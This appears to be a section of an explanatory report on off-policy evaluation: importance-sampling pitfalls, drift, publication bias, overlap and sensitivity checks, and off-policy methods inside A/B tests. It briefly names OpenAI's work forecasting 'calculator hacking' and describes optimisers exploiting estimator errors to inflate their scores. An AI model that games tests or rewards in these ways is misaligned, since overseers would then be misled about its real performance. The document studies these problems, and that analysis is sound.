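The new policy's estimate averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is its true value. Yet nine times out of ten, the old policy has the higher estimate. Larger logs can have the same problem. If the old policy takes B only 0.5% of the time, a log of 100 entries has a 61% chance of containing no B, and the new policy's estimate is then zero.

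When a policy makes many decisions in a row, importance sampling also tends to favour policies that do well in short sequences. Doroudi and colleagues give an example in which half of all sequences have 2 steps and half have 80. Action X earns 1 at each step of a short sequence, action Y earns 1 at each step of a long one, and the logging policy chooses between them at random. A policy that takes Y 99% of the time is worth about 39.6, and one that takes X 99% of the time is worth about 1.4. But the median estimates were 0.01 for the Y policy and 0.98 for the X policy.

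This happens because each step multiplies a sequence's weight, by 1.98 if the step matches the policy and by 0.02 if it doesn't. One short sequence in four matches the X policy at both steps, for a weight of about 3.9. A typical long sequence matches the Y policy at 40 steps and differs at the other 40, so its weight is practically zero. The estimates therefore reflect only the short sequences. In a game or a tutoring program, a bad policy may drive people away early, and an estimator that gives more weight to short sequences could give that policy a higher estimate as a result.

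Doroudi and colleagues propose making a separate estimate for each length and then combining them. This picked the right policy in the example, where the policy did not affect length. When a policy does affect how long people stay, nobody knows in advance how much weight to give each length, and the researchers could offer only a rule of thumb.

Importance sampling can also favour short-sighted policies. In another example, one policy takes a reward of 1 at almost every step, while a better one skips these rewards to reach a place where each step gives 10. The random logging policy seldom reached that place. With 1,000 logged sequences, importance sampling ranked the short-sighted policy higher about 60% of the time. The self-normalised version, which did best at Spotify, did so about 95% of the time.

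### Searching for a policy finds the estimator's errors

In the example with 20 candidates, people designed the policies without looking at the errors in the estimates, so luck alone decided which policy benefited from those errors. A learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the estimate, which it can do by improving decisions or by increasing the error.

Suppose doctors assigned each of 100 patients to treatment A or B by coin toss, and the same 40 would have died on either treatment. An algorithm could produce a policy that recommends the treatment each survivor received and the opposite for each patient who died. The deaths then have zero weight, and the self-normalised estimate is 100% survival, although the true figure is 60%. Importance sampling is unbiased only for a policy fixed without using the logged outcomes.

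Testing on new patients would expose a policy that had memorised the log, but *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) describes a version of the problem that such a test can miss. A policy may recommend rare treatments for very sick patients, who often die on any treatment. Few of the very sick patients in the new data will have received those treatments either, so their deaths again count for little in the estimate. Liu and colleagues therefore consider holding back some of the data for testing, as the AI Clinician's developers did, to be generally insufficient.

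Researchers tested five learning methods in a simulator of brain tumour treatment, where random treatment scores 0 and the best known policy scores 100. On held-back data, the policies from all five had average estimates between 93 and 95. Their true values in the simulator ranged from 14 to 96, and two were worse than a fixed nine-month course of treatment, which scored 68. The best policy came from the researchers' own method, which allows only treatments that doctors had tried on similar patients. The two worst came from methods that assume the current measurements contain everything relevant about the patient, which was untrue in this simulator. When the researchers changed the simulator to make that assumption true, one of those two methods did best.

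A search inside a simulator also favors policies that benefit from the simulator's errors, as happened with the policies for teaching fractions. The shrinkage formula does little to correct this because it assumes an error is equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, whereas a search favors errors that raise it.

### When conditions change after the log ends

Drift is a change in the users, their responses or the system between data collection and deployment. It can make a live result worse than the estimate, as selection error does, or better. Drift often affects all policies together, as when a holiday season raises sales under every policy, whereas selection error mainly inflates the estimate for the chosen policy. A larger log makes each estimate more precise, which reduces selection error but not drift.

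Data from the original period that were not used to choose the policy can help separate the effect of selection from that of drift. Suppose the winning policy's click rate was first estimated at 8.0%, is 7.3% when re-estimated on such data, and is 6.5% live two months later. Ignoring sampling noise and engineering faults, selection accounts for 0.7 points of the shortfall and drift for 0.8. If the old policy's click rate also fell by 0.8 points over those two months, drift has not changed the winner's advantage over it.

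The remedy for drift is to use recent logs and test each policy on a later period than the one it learned from, as the Refraction team did. Shrinkage doesn't correct drift. If conditions are as likely to change in the chosen policy's favour as against it, the best forecast stays the same, but its interval should be wider.

### How selection affects the published record

Companies mostly deploy policies that had high estimates, which makes estimates seem more inflated than they are across all candidates. Suppose t and s are both 1 point and a company deploys only the top tenth of many candidates. Their estimates average about 2.5 points above the mean, and their true values about 1.2. Anyone who checks only these policies will conclude that the method doubles every gain, although it is unbiased across all candidates. The correlation between estimates and true values also drops, from 0.71 for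 all candidates to 0.38 for the deployed ones, because the deployed policies have similar estimates.

When companies deploy only policies with high estimates, good policies with low estimates never reach users, so the record contains few forecasts that were too pessimistic. Criteo could count its false negatives only because it had live results for policies it would have rejected based on their estimates.

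Publication probably makes estimates look more accurate than they are, since teams have less reason to write up comparisons in which their method failed. No one knows how many such comparisons remain unpublished. A preference for significant live results also distorts the published comparisons. Suppose the forecast gain is 2 points, the true gain is 1, and the live test has a standard error of 0.6. The test will be significant only if it measures a gain of about 1.2 or more, and significant results will average about 1.6. On average, the forecast will then appear to be off by about 0.4 points, when it is actually off by 1.

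Choosing an estimator after seeing the live results, as the teams at Spotify and Netflix did, also makes it look more accurate than it is. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a similar problem with rules for deciding which changes to launch. A rule can do well on past experiments because it fits chance patterns in them, then do poorly on new ones, and even an unlimited number of noisy experiments may not remove this bias. OpenAI preregistered its test of its GPT-5.4 forecasts and published the result even though it was unfavourable, so that test was less exposed to these problems.

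## Which checks show whether an estimate can be trusted?

The most informative check before a launch is to use the same method on a policy whose live result is already known. Examining the weights and varying the assumptions takes less effort and should come first, but an estimate can pass those checks and still be wrong, so a live test remains necessary. In simulations, methods from 2026 that use off-policy estimation inside an A/B test have often cut the traffic the test needs by about half.

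### Is there enough relevant data?

Overlap comes first, because no later step can make up for actions missing from the log. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the importance weights divided by the sum of their squares:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of records if all the weights are equal, and falls to 1 if one record has all the weight. In the example with two articles, the 1,000 weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 4,062.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 4,062.5, or about 246. A sample of 246 unweighted visits would give a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, close to the estimate's actual 1.8. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), the measure is a good guide to precision when the weights and outcomes are only weakly related. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*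 (2026) adds the largest weight and the 99th percentile of the weights, which show whether a few records dominate.

The effective sample size can fall very quickly. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) evaluates language models that write N answers to each question and keep the one a scoring model rates highest. On a set of school maths problems, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a policy of random treatment had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 patients, because one patient had almost 99% of the weight.

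A low value is a good reason to reject an importance-sampling estimate. It matters less for the direct method, which doesn't use the weights, although that method's model also needs data on the actions in question.

A high effective sample size is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the site never shows politics to a tenth of its visitors. If the new policy changes only what those visitors see, a log of 1,000 visits has 100 with a weight of 0 and 900 with a weight of 1. The effective sample size is 900, yet the log has no information about a tenth of the new policy's decisions. The average weight reveals this gap, because it is 0.9 when it should be close to 1. Self-normalised estimates remove this warning by rescaling the weights to average 1.

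Effective sample size also can't detect confounding, because its formula uses only the weights, which don't reflect unrecorded influences. In the kidney stone comparison, each treatment went to 350 of the 700 patients. If an analyst ignored stone size, a policy of giving everyone the same treatment would have an effective sample size of 350, whichever treatment it was, but the estimates would favour the worse treatment.

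More even weights don't necessarily make an estimate more accurate. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five configurations of language models on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's scores as the true quality. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80% for the new configurations, but the estimates still put only 47% of pairs of configurations in the right order, about as good as guessing. One problem was that too few of the old model's logged replies resembled what the new configurations would write. Only 19% to 49% were typical of the new configurations, by a measure that counts 90% of a model's own replies as typical.

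### Can the method reproduce a known result?

The simplest check against a known answer is to replay the current policy's log, which should reproduce that policy's actual result. Since the policy and the users are the same, a mismatch beyond chance must come from the probabilities, the code or the simulated environment. Such a replay showed that the test environment caused most of OpenAI's error on calculator hacking.

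Analysts can test importance sampling by estimating the current policy's value and comparing it with the logged average, but only if they recalculate the policy's probabilities. If they use the recorded propensities in both the numerator and denominator of the importance weight, every weight is 1 and the estimate automatically matches the logged average. Landesberg and Narayan recalculated the probabilities for a copy of the logging model with the same prompt and a different random seed. The effective sample size should have been 100% of the log but was 26%, so the recalculated probabilities were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised it to 99%, which hid the problem without correcting the probabilities.

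Live experiments can have null tests too. At Airbnb, Zhang and colleagues checked that interleaving gave both algorithms equal exposure, and in a typical experiment the number of listings shown differed by 0.00%. They also tested an algorithm that moved a random listing to the top of the page. Interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks. A method should pass both the null test and a test with a real difference, because a method that never detects a difference would pass every null test.

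Reproducing the old policy's result doesn't show that a method will work for a policy that makes different choices. To check that, a team needs past A/B tests of policies that differed from the old one about as much as the candidate does, including policies that lost. It should estimate each result from data logged before the test began, and set some tests aside until it has chosen an estimator and a cap. The errors on those tests show how wide the next interval should be. If past estimates missed by 2 percentage points on average, an interval of ±0.5 points is too narrow.

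### How easily would the conclusion change?

A conclusion is fragile if it depends on a choice that analysts could reasonably have made differently. In the two-article example, the old policy earned 5.6%, and the estimate for the new one depends on the cap:

| Cap on the weights | Importance sampling | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 7.4% |

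The new policy looks better than the old one with a cap of 4 but worse with a cap of 3. The self-normalised estimates barely change between the two caps, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. In Criteo's example with registered and unknown customers, self-normalisation would have missed an 11% improvement.

Comparing estimators helps only if they can fail for different reasons. Zhao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms for Personalized News Recommendation*, applied two estimators to MIND, a public log of news recommendations, and took their similar results as a sign of reasonable overlap. But Zhao had to reconstruct the propensities by assuming a ranking rule. A mistake in that assumption would affect both estimates, and the study includes no live test that could reveal it.

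If nobody randomised the log, analysts can ask how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain the result. One answer is the E-value, which for a risk ratio R above 1 is

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

Suppose editors had chosen the two articles by hand. Visitors clicked on B 1.6 times as often as on A, so E is 1.6 + √0.96, or about 2.6. A hidden trait could explain the whole difference if it were linked to both seeing B and clicking by risk ratios of about 2.6 each. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. Finding out whether such a trait exists would take knowledge of the editors and readers that isn't in the log. In the vasopressin study, risk ratios of only 1.46 each would have been enough for a hidden trait to explain the whole difference.

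*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows that this check can make an estimate look more reliable than it is. Rhee used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to learn a policy for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots. One analysis estimated that the policy improved on the doctors' choices, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37. After Rhee subtracted the part of each patient's outcomes predicted by their condition on arrival, the estimated improvement fell by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

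The subtraction should not change the comparison, because both policies face the same patients. The drop therefore suggests that the estimator had counted differences in how ill the patients were as effects of treatment. Part of the drop may have occurred because the revised score also left out a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. The E-value was also rough, because Rhee calculated it by dividing the improvement by its standard error. It therefore grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the improvement stays the same size.

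### Freezing the forecast

Before the launch, analysts should record the forecast, its interval, and the outcome, users and period it covers, as they would in a preregistered study. They should also name a simple baseline, such as no change, and keep copies of the code and any model that grades the results. OpenAI could not fairly score its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much.

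The interval should allow for noise in the estimate, noise in the live result, and changes since the log ended. After the launch, the team scores the forecast and the baseline in the same way. Suppose a site freezes the two-article forecast of 7.7%, with its interval of 4.2% to 11.2%, and the live click rate turns out to be 6.0%. The result is inside the interval, but the forecast missed by 1.7 percentage points. A forecast of no change from 5.6% would have missed by 0.4 points.

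A single score depends heavily on luck, so a team should keep every forecast it froze before the outcome was known, including those that turned out badly wrong. Freezing a forecast prevents anyone from changing it later but doesn't make it more accurate. For example, the registered emulations of drug trials agreed with the trials no better than the unregistered ones.

### Releasing the policy in stages

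In a staged release, a small random share of users gets the new policy first, and the share grows if the results are acceptable. Suppose a site has a million visits a day and a click rate of 5.6%. If 1% of visits get the new policy, one day of data is usually enough to detect a change of about 0.65 percentage points. Detecting a change of 0.1 points would take about six weeks at that share, so the early stages mainly catch serious faults.

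When a new policy's share of traffic changes during a test, teams should compare it with the old policy separately at each share. Suppose a site gets the same number of visits on Friday and Saturday, and the new policy handles 1% of them on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Its click rate is 6.5% against the old policy's 6.0% on Friday, and 4.5% against 4.0% on Saturday. The new policy did better on both days, but its combined rate is 4.5% against the old policy's 5.3% because nearly all its visits came on Saturday, when click rates were lower. Even a correct comparison at a small share of traffic can miss reactions that appear only after a full launch, such as advertisers changing their bids.

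### Using off-policy methods inside an A/B test

An ordinary A/B test compares the average outcomes of two groups and ignores what each policy chose. This is wasteful when the policies often agree, as in this invented example:

| | Article A | Article B | Article C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| New policy | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Weight of each click | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Both policies show A equally often, so clicks on A only add noise to an ordinary test, like customers whom two targeting rules would treat alike. Off-policy methods pool the two groups and give each outcome the weight

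(π_new − π_old) / ((π_new + π_old) / 2)

Here the estimated uplift is the number of clicks on C minus the number on B, divided by the total number of visits. If each article has a click rate of about 5%, the variance of this estimate is about a tenth of the ordinary test's, so a tenth of the visits would give the same precision.

*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* and *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) all arrive at this weight for groups of equal size. Jeunen proves that if a suitable constant is first subtracted from the outcomes, the variance is never higher than in an ordinary test.

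If the policies are identical, every weight is zero and so is the estimate. That is correct, but it means a null test passes automatically and can't expose faults in how the site assigns users or records outcomes. Teams would still need the ordinary comparison to find those faults.

*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) describes a method that also changes what users see. It shows an action more often if the policies disagree about it and its outcome is hard to predict. In the example, almost every visitor would get B or C. This measures the difference between the policies efficiently, but users see a mix that neither policy would choose, and the test yields little information about either policy's overall click rate.

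| | Reported saving | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* | Variance about 19, 2.8 and 1.1 times lower, from the most to the least similar policies | Simulation |
| *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* | A half to a quarter of the data for the same share of wrong choices | Simulated tests built on real viewing data |
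| Gupta and Maji | 39% to 51% of the traffic for the same squared error | Simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 50 times less traffic with interleaving, and 15 to 100 times less with the other quick test | Live use at Airbnb |

Only Airbnb's traffic savings come from live use. Its quick tests save traffic by comparing both algorithms' results for the same search. The 2026 methods estimate the same difference that an A/B test does, whereas Airbnb's quick tests produce a different measure, which agreed only moderately with the later A/B results.

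To use those methods, a team must know or estimate how likely each policy was to take each logged action. The savings shrink when the policies seldom agree. They also shrink when the outcome follows a long series of choices, because even similar policies rarely make all the same choices. The versions for single choices also assume that a click on A doesn't depend on what the visitor saw earlier. If seeing C made people less likely to click on A later, the estimate would miss that harm because A has zero weight. Jeunen cautions that the simulations show which methods do better, but not how much a company would save.

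### Do the checks themselves predict accuracy?

Checking an estimator against tests whose live results are already known has the most direct support, because it compares estimates with real outcomes. Criteo's 39 tests, for example, showed that plain capped estimates were useless for identifying the better policy. But neither Criteo nor Spotify checked whether the estimator that did best on past tests remained the best on later ones.

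No published study appears to show that estimates that pass an effective sample size check or a sensitivity analysis are closer to live results than estimates that fail. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logs unless at least 70% of the logged replies are typical of the new model, but they set that threshold for a benchmark of about 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5's scores in place of live outcomes. Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that covers overlap, hidden influences and how the outcome is defined. The checklist comes from one stroke registry, and Rhee leaves testing it elsewhere to future work.

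A company with a long history of A/B tests could find out which checks are useful by recording the result of each check before the live test, then comparing the errors of estimates that passed with the errors of those that failed. It would need many tests, because Criteo's intervals were already wide with 39 tests, and splitting those into two groups would make the intervals wider.
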